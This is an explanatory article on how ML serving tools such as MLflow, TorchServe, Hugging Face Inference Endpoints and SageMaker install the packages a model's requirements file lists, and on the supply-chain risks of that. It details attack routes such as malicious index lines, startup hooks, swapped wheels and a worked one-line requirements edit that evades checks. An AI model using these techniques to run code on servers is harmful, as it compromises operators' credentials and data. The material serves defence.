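# Automatic installation of the Python packages that machine learning models declare

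## What is a requirements file, and what happens when one is installed?

A requirements file is a text file, usually named `requirements.txt`, that lists the packages needed by a program written in Python, the language of most machine learning software. A package is a bundle of Python code published under a name for others to reuse. The standard installer, pip, reads the file and downloads each package from a package index, a server that supplies packages by name. The public default is PyPI, the Python Package Index. Pip then copies the contents of each package into an environment, the set of libraries available to one Python program.

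Machine learning models often come with a requirements file. When someone deploys the model, a serving tool (software that loads a trained model and uses it to answer prediction requests) can read the file and install the listed packages without anyone checking the list. This saves a lot of tedious work, but it also puts other people's code on the server, and some of that code runs during installation or soon after. Anyone who can influence the list, or any package installed because of it, can therefore run code on the server.

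### Why weights alone do not run

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Running it also requires code that uses the weights in the right sequence of calculations, and that code is usually part of a library such as PyTorch or scikit-learn. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the file formats of five popular libraries and found that several store only the weights. With Keras's weights-only files, TensorFlow's training checkpoints and PyTorch's weights-only mode, the recipient has to supply the model's definition separately. Even formats that store the whole model can depend on code outside the file. A scikit-learn model saved with pickle, Python's built-in method for writing objects to disk, refers to scikit-learn's classes by name, so the loading machine needs scikit-learn.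 PyTorch needs the definition of any custom class at load time, even when the file contains the full model.

The version of a package matters too, because libraries rename classes and rearrange their internals between releases. A model saved with one release can fail under the next or, worse, load and give different answers. MLflow, an open-source platform for packaging and serving models, therefore infers which packages a model uses and records their versions when the developer saves it. It installs those versions when the model is served. MLflow's documentation advises developers to rely on the inferred list because packages other than those used in training are "prone to unexpected behavior".

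### Reading the two files

The requirements file below is an invented example for a model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription. It follows pip's *Requirements File Format*, in which each line is either something to install or an argument to pip.

```
--extra-index-url ${TEAM_INDEX}
scikit-learn==1.3.2
pandas>=2.0,<3
churn-features @ git+${TEAM_GIT}/churn-features.git@v1.4
-r common.txt
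```

The first line is an option that adds a second package index alongside PyPI, and it applies to the entire run, not just the line below it. `${TEAM_INDEX}` stands for an environment variable, a named value stored on the machine, outside the file. pip reads the value when it runs, so developers can keep passwords and access tokens out of the file.

`scikit-learn==1.3.2` is a version pin, which accepts only that exact version. `pandas>=2.0,<3` is a range, which accepts any version from 2.0 up to but not including 3. `pandas` on its own would accept any stable release.

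The fourth line tells pip to bypass the indexes for that package and fetch the revision labeled `v1.4` from a Git repository (Git is the standard system for storing the history of source code). If the line gave a branch name instead of `v1.4`, pip would fetch whatever the branch held at the time of installation. The `name @ address` form also works for an ordinary archive on any web server, and a line can also be the path of a package file on disk. MLflow's documentation shows how to use a path for private libraries. The developer puts `custom_package.whl` in the model's folder and lists its path.

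The line `-r common.txt` adds everything listed in another requirements file, `common.txt`. According to pip's *User Guide*, a requirements file can also be at a web address, so part of a model's list may be stored on a server that someone else edits. A line starting with `-c` refers to a constraints file, which limits the versions of packages without adding any packages to the list.

Someone skimming this file for package names would see three and miss the two lines that most affect where packages come from. Programs other than pip can also miss lines like these, because the full syntax follows pip's internal options and pip's maintainers intend it for pip alone.

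Conda is a different installer, which handles Python itself and non-Python software as well as Python packages. Its counterpart to the requirements file is the conda environment file. The short one below is also invented and follows the layout of those that MLflow writes:

```
name: churn-model
channels:
- conda-forge
dependencies:
- python=3.10.13
- pip
- pip:
  - scikit-learn==1.3.2
  - pandas==2.0.3
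  - cloudpickle==3.0.0
```

The first line names the environment. The `channels` entry tells conda where to look for packages. Conda's *Managing channels* defines a channel as a location that stores packages. In practice, it is the web address of a directory of packages. conda-forge is a large channel run by volunteers. Among the dependencies, `python=3.10.13` makes conda install that version of the Python interpreter, and `pip` makes it install pip. The three lines under `pip:` go to pip, which by default fetches those packages from PyPI. The file therefore uses two installers, which get packages from two sources controlled by different people.

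Two channels can hold packages of the same name. Conda chooses between them by searching the channels in the order listed and, as Anaconda documents, moves to the next only if the package is missing from the current one. On the command line, the leftmost channel has the highest priority. pip does not rank its indexes this way, and dependency confusion depends on that difference.

MLflow writes a file of each kind into the model's folder. It also writes a third file, `python_env.yaml`, for people who prefer virtualenv, a lighter program for creating environments. This file contains a Python version, the versions of pip and two build tools, and the line `-r requirements.txt`.

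### From the list to the environment

When a server receives the model, pip first reads the three packages listed under `pip:` in the environment file above. It classifies each entry as a web address, a local directory, a local package file, or a name with or without a version. For each name, it then queries the index for the files that exist. pip has only the name to identify the package, since nothing in `cloudpickle==3.0.0` identifies the people who wrote cloudpickle.

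Next, pip chooses versions. According to its installation manual, pip picks the latest version that satisfies the constraints, but keeps an already installed version unless the user requests an upgrade. With three exact pins, pip has little to choose until it reads what those packages need. Scikit-learn, for example, depends on numpy, scipy, joblib and threadpoolctl. These are transitive dependencies, which pip installs because another package needs them, not because the model's list includes them. They can have dependencies of their own, so pip repeats the search until nothing is missing. In an example from Astral's *Resolution*, the documentation of a faster installer named uv, the single line `flask>=2.0.0` expands to seven packages.

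The search can run into conflicts. If one package requires version 1.0.0 or later of a library and another requires 2.0.0 or later, the installer has to choose 2.0.0 or later. If two packages require different exact versions, the installer has to fall back to an older release of one of those packages. Astral describes a case with two equally valid solutions, where different installers may choose different ones.

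So a model's list fixes less than it appears to. The environment file above pins three packages and, like the lists that MLflow writes by default, leaves joblib, for one, to whatever is newest on the day within scikit-learn's limits. Somebody who publishes a new joblib release can change the next installation without anyone touching the model. (A lockfile, which records every package in the environment, addresses this.)

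pip can then download the files, which come in two forms. A wheel is a ZIP archive containing, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, exactly the files that the installer has to copy. A source distribution is a compressed archive of the original source code, and pip has to build a wheel from it before it can install anything. Packages with compiled parts need separate wheels for different operating systems and processors, and when none fits the machine, pip falls back to the source distribution if there is one. PyTorch publishes wheels only. Because pip looks for the latest version, a new release that exists only as source also beats an older release with a perfectly good wheel.

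In the last step, pip unpacks the wheels into the environment's `site-packages` directory, installing dependencies before the packages that need them. The serving tool can then start Python and load the model.

### The three moments at which a package's code runs

pip first builds any package that comes as a source distribution. It creates a temporary environment, installs the build tools that the package specifies, and runs the package's chosen build program to produce the metadata and the wheel. pip's *Build System Interface* describes this environment as isolated, meaning that the build tools do not disturb the user's installed libraries. The build code can still read files and open network connections like any other program. The build tools are themselves downloaded packages, and none of them appears in the model's requirements file.

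Older packages keep their build instructions in `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* describes a test in which researchers copied the well-known package certifi, renamed the copy certify, and added two lines to its `setup.py` that write a text file to the temporary directory. When they installed the copy with pip, the output showed a normal, successful installation, and the text file was there. Veracode sells security software, but the test is easy to repeat, and the *Secure installs* page of pip's own manual also warns that default use "involves running arbitrary code from distributions".

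Pip can start building a package before selecting it for installation. It uses packages' dependencies to choose versions, and some source distributions must be built to determine those dependencies. `pip download` can therefore also run a package's code, though a cautious person might use it to fetch the package for inspection.

It is harder to say how often this happens on a model server. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* cites Christopher Ariza's count that 454 of the top 1,000 PyPI packages still shipped a `setup.py` in 2026. That overstates the exposure, since many of those packages also offer wheels, which pip can install without a build. But one source-only package among the transitive dependencies is enough to cause a build, and a Git entry like the fourth line above always causes one.

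Wheels remove this first opportunity to run code. Python's *PEP 427*, the design document that introduced them, lists as one motive that source packages run arbitrary code to build and install. But a wheel can contain a startup hook, which gives it a second opportunity every time Python starts in that environment. Python scans `site-packages` for files ending in `.pth`, which are meant to add directories to the list of places where Python looks for code. For historical reasons, Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`, and semicolons let an author put a whole program on that line. Python also tries to import a module named `sitecustomize`, meant for system administrators, and, outside virtual environments, usually one named `usercustomize`. According to Python's *site* documentation, executable `.pth` lines run whether or not anything uses the package. The `-S` option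 turns off all of these hooks, but it also removes the usual path to installed packages, so running a model server with it is impractical.

In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm, a package for calling language models, included a file named `litellm_init.pth` that sent cloud credentials to an attacker's server whenever Python started. MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution*, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, now lists Python startup hooks and describes them as hard to prevent because they abuse a system feature.

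The Python developers have begun to retire the `import` lines in `.pth` files. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, introduced `.start` files, which name a function for Python to call at startup. The old lines still run in 3.15, unless a matching `.start` file replaces them, and stop running in 3.18. Warsaw (2026), who proposed the change in *PEP 829*, argues that named functions are easier to audit than free-form code but concedes that a malicious package can use them just as well. The Python Steering Council wrote in its *PEP 829* acceptance notice that the changes "do not materially alter the broader threat model". Models will continue to use older versions of Python. The sample environment file in MLflow's documentation specifies Python 3.9.8, so a serving tool that recreates that environment also restores the old `.pth` behaviour, even if the rest of the server is up to date.

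The third moment is import, when a program loads the package. Python then runs the package's `__init__.py` file. Malicious versions of lightning, a library for training PyTorch models, used this route in April 2026. Importing the package started a background thread that ran the harmful code, and the import returned normally. A package that is never imported can't run code this way, but that gives a model server little protection, since most packages are on the list because the model's code imports them.

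### What that code can reach

A package's code runs with the permissions of the account that started the process. Python doesn't restrict packages any further, and it has no equivalent of the permission prompts for phone apps. During a build, the code runs under the account that runs the installer. At startup and import, it usually runs under the serving process's account, which may be on another machine with different secrets.

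A model server tends to be a valuable target for attackers. It typically holds cloud credentials for fetching model files from storage, and tokens for a model registry or private package index. The data in prediction requests passes through it, and other models may be stored on the same disk. The litellm payload also took secrets from Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. Such secrets can give access to databases and services on other machines.

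An attacker can get code into that position without editing the model's list. Typosquatting means publishing a harmful package under a name that resembles a known one, such as certify for certifi. Dependency confusion means publishing a package on a public index under the name of one that exists only on another index, so that installers fetch the wrong one. A hijacked release is a harmful version of a genuine package that an attacker publishes after gaining control of the package's accounts or build process.

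## Which tools install the packages a model names, and when?

A harmful package can't affect a model server until something installs it there. Serving tools differ widely in whether and when they install the packages a model lists. Some run pip on the list as soon as someone deploys the model. Others do so only if an administrator has turned the feature on. Still others compare the list with the installed packages and print a warning. MLflow does all of these, depending on the command, as its documentation and source code show.

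### How MLflow decides what to list

Suppose a developer trains the customer-churn model on a laptop with Python 3.10.13 and scikit-learn 1.3.2, then saves it with `mlflow.sklearn.log_model()`. According to MLflow's source code, it then starts a second Python process, loads the saved model there, and records which packages that process imports. This leaves out unrelated packages installed on the laptop, such as plotting libraries and notebook software. If the developer supplies an example input, MLflow also makes a prediction with it, which catches packages that the model imports only when making predictions.

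MLflow then pins each package to its installed version. It removes any package that another one on the list already requires, which is why numpy doesn't appear beside scikit-learn and why joblib was missing from the example file. It adds a pin for MLflow itself if there isn't one. In the documentation's scikit-learn example, the final list contains only mlflow, scikit-learn and cloudpickle (a library that saves Python objects to disk).

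The result usually records what the model used. But if the second process fails or takes too long, MLflow can log a warning and fall back to a standard list for the library. An environment variable makes it stop with an error instead. Inference can also miss packages. According to MLflow, the usual sign is a server that stops with `No module named 'cv2'`. Adding `opencv-python` fixes this, because that package supplies the `cv2` module even though their names differ.

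Developers can add packages with the `extra_pip_requirements` argument or replace the inferred list with `pip_requirements`. Both accept `-r` and `-c` lines.

MLflow skips the import test if the developer's working directory contains a project managed with uv. It looks for `pyproject.toml`, which describes the project, and `uv.lock`, uv's lockfile, and exports the project's pinned packages from them. The source code shows that MLflow also extracts the addresses of private package indexes from the lockfile and adds an `--extra-index-url` line for each at the top of the model's requirements, which the documentation's description of the feature doesn't mention. A uv lockfile records which index supplied each package, but an `--extra-index-url` line applies to the entire installation. A developer who never used that option can therefore produce a model that makes pip search two indexes for every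 name.

MLflow can run pip even when saving a model. If a package is listed twice with different version limits, MLflow calls `pip install --dry-run` to check whether the limits are compatible. A dry run leaves the environment unchanged but, like `pip download`, can run a source distribution's build code. These checks should be rare, since most lists have no such duplicates.

Finally, MLflow writes its three environment files into the model's folder. If the developer supplied constraints, it normally writes a `constraints.txt` as well. It can also lock the transitive dependencies, but doesn't by default.

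All of these are ordinary text files. MLflow's developers advise against editing them by hand because the next save overwrites the changes, but an edit made after the last save stays. The command `mlflow models update-pip-requirements` also changes a saved model's list. It does not accept addresses in the model registry, a catalogue of model versions, because the files there are meant to be read-only.

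### From the saved model to a running server

The developer, or a colleague on another machine, can now start a server with one command:

```
mlflow models serve -m runs:/<run_id>/model -p 5001
```

The command specifies a model and a network port but no packages, and the person typing it may never have opened the requirements file.

MLflow first downloads the model's folder, then uses an environment manager to create a Python environment for the model. MLflow's *Command-Line Interface* lists `virtualenv` as the default manager for this command. In that mode, if the machine lacks Python 3.10.13, MLflow installs it with pyenv, a tool for installing specific versions of Python. MLflow then creates an empty environment with venv, which is part of Python.

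`python_env.yaml` lists what MLflow installs in the environment. The build tools (pip, setuptools and wheel) come first, then pip installs the packages in `requirements.txt` and their transitive dependencies. pip runs the build code of any source distribution at this point, before the model answers any requests.

Once the environment is ready, MLflow activates it and starts a web server inside it. Python runs any startup hooks that the packages installed. The server then loads the model, which imports scikit-learn. A program can then send a customer's details to the `/invocations` address on port 5001 and receive a prediction.

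MLflow never shows the list for approval. Its developers describe this as a convenience, and it does save the colleague from having to know anything about scikit-learn versions. But anyone who decides to serve a model is also deciding to run whatever its list brings in.

MLflow names each environment after a hash of the Python version and the listed dependencies, and reuses an existing environment with the same name. A second `serve` on the same machine is therefore quick and keeps the package versions that pip chose the first time. A new machine has to install the packages again, so two servers with identical lists can end up with different versions of joblib if they were set up a month apart.

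The command `mlflow models prepare-env` installs the packages without starting a server, so that later commands start quickly. `mlflow models predict`, which makes predictions from a file, builds an environment the same way `serve` does. So does the Python function `mlflow.models.predict()`, which MLflow recommends for testing a model before deployment. The test helps find missing packages, but it installs the same packages, so running it on an important machine is a poor way to start checking whether an unfamiliar model is safe.

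The separate environment keeps one model's scikit-learn from replacing another's, but it does much less for security. When MLflow launches a command inside the environment, it copies all the parent process's environment variables, so the model's packages can read any cloud credentials among them.

### Which MLflow calls install, and which only warn

The `--env-manager` option has four values:

- `local` uses the Python environment that is already there.
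- `virtualenv` uses pyenv and venv, then installs from `python_env.yaml` and `requirements.txt`.
- `uv` uses uv to create the environment. If the model was saved from a uv project, its folder can also include the lockfile, from which uv can restore the exact environment.
- `conda` builds the environment from `conda.yaml`.

The simplest way to turn off automatic installation in MLflow is to run `serve --env-manager local`. The server then starts without installing anything from the model's list and fails if a needed package is missing, so the administrator has to supply the packages.

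Many Python programs use MLflow models without starting a server by calling `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model()`, which loads the model into the current process. This function also reads `requirements.txt`, but only to compare it with the environment. According to the source code, MLflow gives separate warnings for mismatched package versions and a different Python version, then loads the model anyway. The caller can turn off both warnings with `suppress_warnings=True`.

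The function is safer than `serve` because it never calls pip. Using it to open a stranger's model is still unsafe, since it adds the model's own code directory to Python's search path and runs the model's loading code.

Databricks, the company that created MLflow, sells a hosted data platform built around it. Its *Log, load, and register MLflow models* tells notebook users what to do after such a warning. They call `get_model_dependencies`, which downloads the model's package list and returns the file's path, and then pass that path to `%pip install`. Here a person starts the installation and can read the file first, although the two commands sit together in the instructions and it is easy to run them without looking.

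A third function, `spark_udf()`, applies a model to large tables with Apache Spark, a system that divides data processing among many machines. It can build an environment or use the existing one. The documentation in its source code contradicts itself about the default, giving it first as `local` and later calling `virtualenv` "the default option". In the code, MLflow uses `local` if the caller neither chooses an option nor supplies an environment prepared earlier. It then warns about mismatches and recommends `conda`.

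If the caller follows that recommendation, the installation can spread beyond one server. If Spark's machines share storage, MLflow prepares the environment once and they all use it. Otherwise, MLflow sends the model to the worker machines, and each one that runs the job prepares its own environment. Every worker in the cluster may then install the packages on a single list, and these workers often have access to the company's data.

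MLflow's `build-docker` command installs a model's packages with pip while building a container image, before any server starts. The image is a packaged file system containing the model and its packages, from which an operator can start any number of identical servers.

The name `local` is misleading in this command because it refers to the Python inside the new image, and MLflow still installs the model's packages there. The code for this installation step once had a command injection flaw. MLflow chooses `local` automatically if the model specifies a Python version and doesn't need Java, and otherwise chooses `virtualenv`. The operator can also build an image without naming a model. In that case, MLflow installs the packages when the container starts, because it has no list to install from until somebody supplies a model.

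### The conda packages that virtualenv leaves out

When a model needs software that pip doesn't provide, such as a system library, the developer can list a conda package for it in `conda.yaml`. But the default environment manager, virtualenv, can't install conda packages.

If a model has only a conda environment file, as older ones do, MLflow extracts the Python version, the versions of pip, setuptools and wheel, and the packages under `pip:`. It leaves out every other conda dependency, warns that these packages "will not be installed in the resulting environment", and continues the installation. If the model needs one of the missing packages, it fails when it tries to load or later, when a request first uses that package.

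Newer models may not produce the warning. Their folders contain `python_env.yaml`, which refers to the model's dependencies only through the line `-r requirements.txt`, and MLflow copies only pip packages into `requirements.txt`. Conda packages that the developer added stay in `conda.yaml`, which virtualenv mode doesn't need to read.

The three files may describe different environments, and the command used to serve the model determines which description applies. A reviewer who checks only `requirements.txt` and then serves the model with `--env-manager conda` has not checked the channels or the conda packages. Editing only the `pip:` section of `conda.yaml` would change a conda deployment but not a default one.

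### TorchServe leaves installation off

TorchServe is a server for PyTorch models that Amazon and Meta maintain jointly. It takes models as `.mar` files, archives that hold the weights, the code for handling requests and any extra files, which can include a requirements file. According to PyTorch's *Advanced configuration*, TorchServe installs the packages in the requirements file only if `install_py_dep_per_model` is set to `true`, and the default is `false`.

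By default, TorchServe ignores the requirements file, and the model can use only the packages already on the server. If the administrator changes the setting to `true`, TorchServe runs pip when it registers the model, which happens when someone adds the model to the running server or the server loads it at startup. The developer can also put a package in the archive as a zip or tar.gz file and name it in the requirements file, so the archive can supply its own code without a package index.

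By default, TorchServe installs these packages in the model's own directory rather than the main Python environment. A model's configuration can specify a virtual environment instead. As with MLflow, the aim is to prevent version conflicts. TorchServe's worker processes, which run the model's code, can read all of the server's environment variables except any the administrator excludes by name. PyTorch gives AWS credentials as an example of what these variables might contain.

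The default is reasonable, but the setting covers the whole server. An administrator who needs one extra package for one trusted model has to turn on installation for every model with a requirements file, including any that colleagues register later. Installing that package by hand avoids this but takes more work each time the model changes.

TorchServe's developers no longer maintain it, and PyTorch warns that they plan no further security patches. Its late releases tightened other defaults by requiring callers to have an access token and turning off the interface for adding models to a running server. Old installations keep the defaults of the version they run.

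### Hosted services that install on the customer's behalf

With a hosted service, the customer chooses a model and the provider runs it. Hugging Face operates the largest public collection of models, each in a repository that anyone can view or copy, and sells a hosting service called Inference Endpoints. According to Hugging Face's *Add custom Dependencies*, a model's publisher only has to add a file named `requirements.txt` to the repository. The service installs the packages listed in it when it creates the endpoint, without anyone having to turn on a setting.

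The feature belongs to the service's default container. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints Container Types* distinguishes this container from those for particular jobs, such as Text Generation Inference for language models, and from those that customers build themselves. Hugging Face's *Inference Toolkit*, which describes the software inside the default container, calls it a fallback for models that the faster engines don't support. So the feature is more likely to affect an unusual model with custom code than a popular language model, and customers are less likely to know the unusual model's packages.

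The list can also upgrade packages already installed in the container, according to Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints Version*. A customer who trusts the default container because Hugging Face assembled it may therefore be running package versions chosen by the model's publisher instead.

Hugging Face's descriptions differ slightly on when Inference Endpoints installs packages. According to its page on dependencies, the service installs them when it creates the endpoint and its image. According to Hugging Face's *Serve any model with Inference Endpoints + Custom Handlers* (2024), an article on its community blog, the service detects and uses `requirements.txt` on startup, along with `handler.py`, a file of custom code. The difference matters for an endpoint that adds copies of itself when traffic rises. If each copy runs pip as it starts, copies can have different versions of an unpinned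 package even though no one has redeployed the model.

Such packages are common in the examples that Hugging Face gives its users. The sample requirements files on these pages name five packages: `optimum`, `mkl-include`, `mkl`, `diffusers` and `holidays`. Only `optimum` has an exact version. `diffusers` can be any release from 0.31.0 onward, and the other three can be any version.

The community article lists three ways to add a custom handler to a model: copy the model's repository, change the original, or create a new repository that holds only `handler.py` and, if needed, `requirements.txt`. Someone who doesn't own the original has to propose the change in a pull request, which the owner can accept. Whoever owns the repository controls later changes to its package list, so the customer has that control over a copy or a new repository but not over someone else's original.

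Databricks Model Serving is a hosted service for models saved with MLflow. When a customer creates an endpoint or updates it to a new model version, the service builds a container image from the model and its recorded environment. It installs the packages on a build machine, before the server handles any requests. Every copy of the server starts from that image, so all copies have the same packages.

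SageMaker, Amazon's cloud machine learning service, loads models from an archive called `model.tar.gz`. Hugging Face's *sagemaker huggingface inference toolkit*, the package that runs Hugging Face models there, shows the layout. The weights are at the top level, and a `code` folder contains `inference.py`, with the custom code, and `requirements.txt`, with the additional dependencies. When SageMaker's container starts, it runs pip on `requirements.txt` before launching the model server. Pip installs the packages into the container's existing Python, alongside the ones Amazon supplied, and can replace those.

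SageMaker can also run MLflow models, in which case MLflow's installation rules apply. The command `mlflow sagemaker build-and-push-container` builds a general image and uploads it to the customer's account. It has no option for naming a model, so the image can't contain any model's packages. MLflow creates the model's environment after SageMaker has started the container and supplied the model.

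Companies that run their own servers can get a similar arrangement with Seldon Core, which runs models on Kubernetes. Its first version includes a ready-made MLflow server that reads the model's `conda.yaml` and builds the conda environment at startup, which can take minutes. Kubernetes replaces failed servers and adds new ones automatically, so the installation can happen again at any time, with whatever the conda channels and PyPI then offer. Seldon Core 2 uses a different server, MLServer, and the operator can give it an environment packed in advance.

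### Lists written by the person who deploys

Ray Serve and BentoML install packages too, but the person deploying the model normally lists them. Ray Serve is part of Ray, a system for running Python programs across a cluster. A deployment can include a `runtime_env` setting that lists pip packages or gives the path of a requirements file. Ray then creates a virtual environment on the machine that will run the model, installs the packages in it, and starts the process. The environment can also use packages already installed on the cluster. Without this setting, Ray installs no extra packages.

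BentoML bundles a model, the code that serves it and a list of dependencies into a Bento. Developers traditionally write the list in `bentofile.yaml`, but newer versions also accept it as Python code. Developers usually then run `bentoml containerize`, which installs the listed packages while building a container image.

An older version of BentoML could also install packages immediately before serving. According to *Environment Manager*, from the documentation for version 1.1.11, `bentoml serve --env conda` created a conda environment from the Bento's dependencies and ran the server inside it. By default, `bentoml serve` used the current environment.

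Who writes the list matters because a deployer who writes it has seen it at least once. In practice, though, the list a deployer supplies may be the publisher's. If a model's publisher supplies a requirements file, the quickest way to make the model work in Ray is to give `runtime_env` the path of that file. Ray will then install the publisher's choices just as MLflow would. The same applies to a Bento that one team builds and another deploys.

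### The transformers library stops and names the package

Some tools identify a missing package but don't install it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, includes code for many model designs. A repository can supply its own Python code for a design that the library lacks, but the library runs that code only if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`.

Before running such a file, transformers reads it to find its imports. It ignores imports inside a `try` block, where the author has provided for a missing package, and some that apply only to machines with a particular graphics library. It then tries to import each of the rest. If any are missing, it stops with an error that lists them and gives a `pip install` command for the user to run.

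Newer versions of transformers have a similar check for custom text-generation code. If the repository includes a `requirements.txt`, the library compares it with the installed packages and raises an error if they don't satisfy it. Inference Endpoints, from the same company, installs the packages listed in the same kind of file, but with transformers the user has to install them.

The error leaves a person to decide whether to run pip, but someone who has already waited for a large download is likely to paste the suggested command and carry on. When the command comes from the import check, it can also name the wrong package, because it uses the module's name. For a file that imports `cv2`, the error suggests `pip install cv2`, but the intended package is `opencv-python`.

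### Ultralytics installs what the weights refer to

Ultralytics develops YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images, and a Python library that loads them. Unlike transformers, this library can install a package because a weights file refers to it, even without a requirements file.

The usual `.pt` file for one of these models contains a complete PyTorch model, saved with pickle. As with the scikit-learn model in the previous section, the file refers to classes by the names of the modules that define them. If a module is missing, Python raises an error that includes the module's name. In the Ultralytics versions from 2025 that support the YOLO12 models, the loading function, `torch_safe_load`, catches that error. It handles a few known names separately, including one that identifies files from the older YOLOv5. For any other name, it prints a warning, passes the name to the function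 `check_requirements`, and tries to load the file again.

`check_requirements` runs the installer if the machine is online and the AutoInstall feature is on, as it is by default. Setting the environment variable `YOLO_AUTOINSTALL` to `false` turns the feature off. The new package goes into the current environment, alongside the program's other packages. In the warning, Ultralytics says it will remove this behaviour in the future. A given version still has it if its `torch_safe_load` calls `check_requirements`.

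AutoInstall adds more risk to weights files shared in good faith than to malicious ones. A pickle file can run code as Python loads it, so an attacker who writes the file doesn't need AutoInstall. But suppose a company trains a YOLO model with a private module called `factory_layers` and sends the weights to a partner who doesn't have the module. The partner's machine will try to install a package named `factory_layers` from PyPI. The installation fails with an error if nobody has registered that name, but if a stranger has registered it, the machine installs the stranger's code.

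### The tools compared

The table shows what each tool does when a model or deployment includes a list of packages. "On" means nobody has to enable installation separately. A container counts as a separate environment only if the tool creates it for that model's packages.

| Tool | What it reads | When it installs | On or off by default | Separate environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow `serve`, `predict` and `prepare-env` | `python_env.yaml` and `requirements.txt`; `conda.yaml` with conda | Before the model loads, if no matching environment exists | On | Yes |
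| MLflow `load_model()` | `requirements.txt`, to compare versions | Never; it warns | No installation | No |
| MLflow `spark_udf()` | The same files as `serve` | Before or during the Spark job | Off | Yes, when on |
| MLflow `build-docker` with a model | The same files as `serve` | During the image build | On | Yes, the image |
| TorchServe | Requirements file in the `.mar` archive | When someone registers the model | Off | Model's own directory, or a virtual environment on request |
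| Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, default container | `requirements.txt` in the model repository | At endpoint creation or startup | On | No, the default container's packages |
| Seldon Core 1, MLflow server | `conda.yaml` | When the server starts | On | Yes |
| Databricks Model Serving | The MLflow model's environment files | When a customer creates or updates the endpoint | On | Yes, the image |
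| Amazon SageMaker, Hugging Face container | `code/requirements.txt` in `model.tar.gz` | When the container starts | On | No, the container's Python |
| Ray Serve | `runtime_env` in the deployment's settings | Before the model's process starts | Off until someone sets it | Yes, with access to the cluster's packages |
| BentoML `containerize` | `bentofile.yaml` or Python code | During the image build | On | Yes, the image |
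| BentoML 1.1.11 `serve --env conda` | `bentofile.yaml` | Before the server starts | Off | Yes |
| Transformers | Imports in the model's code; `requirements.txt` for custom generation | Never; it stops with an error | No installation | No |
| Ultralytics, 2025 versions with YOLO12 | Module names in the weights file | When loading fails on a missing module | On | No |

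## What can someone who controls a model's requirements file do?

An attacker first needs control of a model's package list. Anyone with an account can publish a model on a public hub such as Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who copy a popular model and present the altered copy as an improvement, or who take over a trusted maintainer's account and alter the original. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) adds that an attacker can register an abandoned name that once belonged to a respected organisation. Both papers mainly concern harmful code inside models, but the same access lets an attacker edit the package list. Inside a company, write access to the storage behind a shared model registry is enough to edit the list.

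### What the attacker can write in the file

The invented lines below each use the file in a different way.

```
tabular-helpers==0.3.1
report-tools @ <address of an archive or Git repository>
--extra-index-url <address of another index>
image-reader==1.2.0
code/custom_package.whl
```

The line `tabular-helpers==0.3.1` names a package that the attacker has published on PyPI. Anyone can register an unused name there, and the package can do something useful as well as something harmful. The line looks just like one for a legitimate package. But the package is public, so researchers can inspect it and PyPI's administrators can remove it.

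The `report-tools` line points to an address the attacker controls instead of PyPI. The attacker can replace the file there at any time. A web server can also send a harmless file to a known security company and a harmful one to everyone else.

An attacker who adds `--extra-index-url` to the file can offer packages from their own index under any name that pip looks up, including transitive dependencies that the file doesn't list. `--index-url` replaces PyPI, so every package that pip looks up by name comes from the attacker's server, even though the names and versions in the file are unchanged.

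The attacker can also list a genuine old release with a known flaw. For example, a hypothetical `image-reader==1.2.0` might mishandle damaged image files. Installing it does no harm until the attacker sends such an image in a prediction request. This takes more work than the other methods and requires access to the running server. But there is no harmful package to find, and old versions are normal in these files because MLflow records the ones used in training. The sample list in MLflow's documentation pins `mlflow==2.9.2`, which has a critical flaw according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-423* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

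A wheel can be packed beside the model, as in MLflow's own example, `code/custom_package.whl`, although MLflow recommends a private package index or cloud storage for production. Databricks documents this method too, along with a function, `add_libraries_to_model()`, that packs all of a model's dependencies beside it as wheels so that the server gets exactly the libraries used in training. A model folder full of wheels can therefore be ordinary. An attacker could replace one of the wheels with an altered copy that has the same name and version. If that copy has never been on a package index, the index's malware checks and other users' reports won't cover it.

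An attacker can also add a package to `python_env.yaml`, alongside the build tools, without changing `requirements.txt`. If the operator uses conda, a different channel in `conda.yaml` can change where the Python interpreter itself comes from.

### A worked example with one changed line

Suppose the company from the earlier examples rebuilds its customer-churn model with XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees. It stores the trained trees in XGBoost's JSON-based format, which, according to Digregorio and colleagues, saves no executable code. The requirements file contains three lines:

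```
mlflow==3.8.1
xgboost==2.1.4
pandas==2.2.3
```

An intruder with write access to the registry's storage changes the last line to `pandas-churn-tools==2.2.3`, a package that the intruder has just published on PyPI. This package lists pandas 2.2.3 as a dependency, so pip still installs the genuine pandas and the model works as before.

The next time a colleague serves the model, MLflow finds no existing environment for the new list and builds one. The model never imports `pandas-churn-tools`, but its code can still run while pip builds the package or, through a startup hook, when Python starts. Either way, it runs before the server answers its first request.

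The usual checks on a model would miss this:

- A digest of the model file still matches the recorded one, because the intruder didn't touch that file.
- Model scanners find nothing in the trees. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, as focused on pickle-based files. ModelScan covers more formats but relies on lists of unsafe functions, imports and operators.
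- An antivirus program finds no malware in the model's folder, because the harmful code is on PyPI.
- A search for leaked passwords and access tokens finds none.
- An accuracy test gives the same result as before. If the tester uses `mlflow.models.predict()`, the test itself installs the harmful package.

Ali and Case built ModelShield, which runs a model and records the requests its process makes to the operating system. It labels this activity as part of loading or execution, the phase in which the model makes predictions. This avoids some weaknesses of scanning files, but pip finishes installing packages before the model starts to load, so installation belongs to neither phase. An analyst who tests the model in an environment that already contains XGBoost never installs the intruder's package.

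Comparing every file in the folder with the previous version would reveal the change. Calling `load_model()` in an existing environment should also produce a warning that `pandas-churn-tools` is missing, but people who often get warnings about small version differences may not read this one closely.

### CVE-2025-15379 turned list entries into commands

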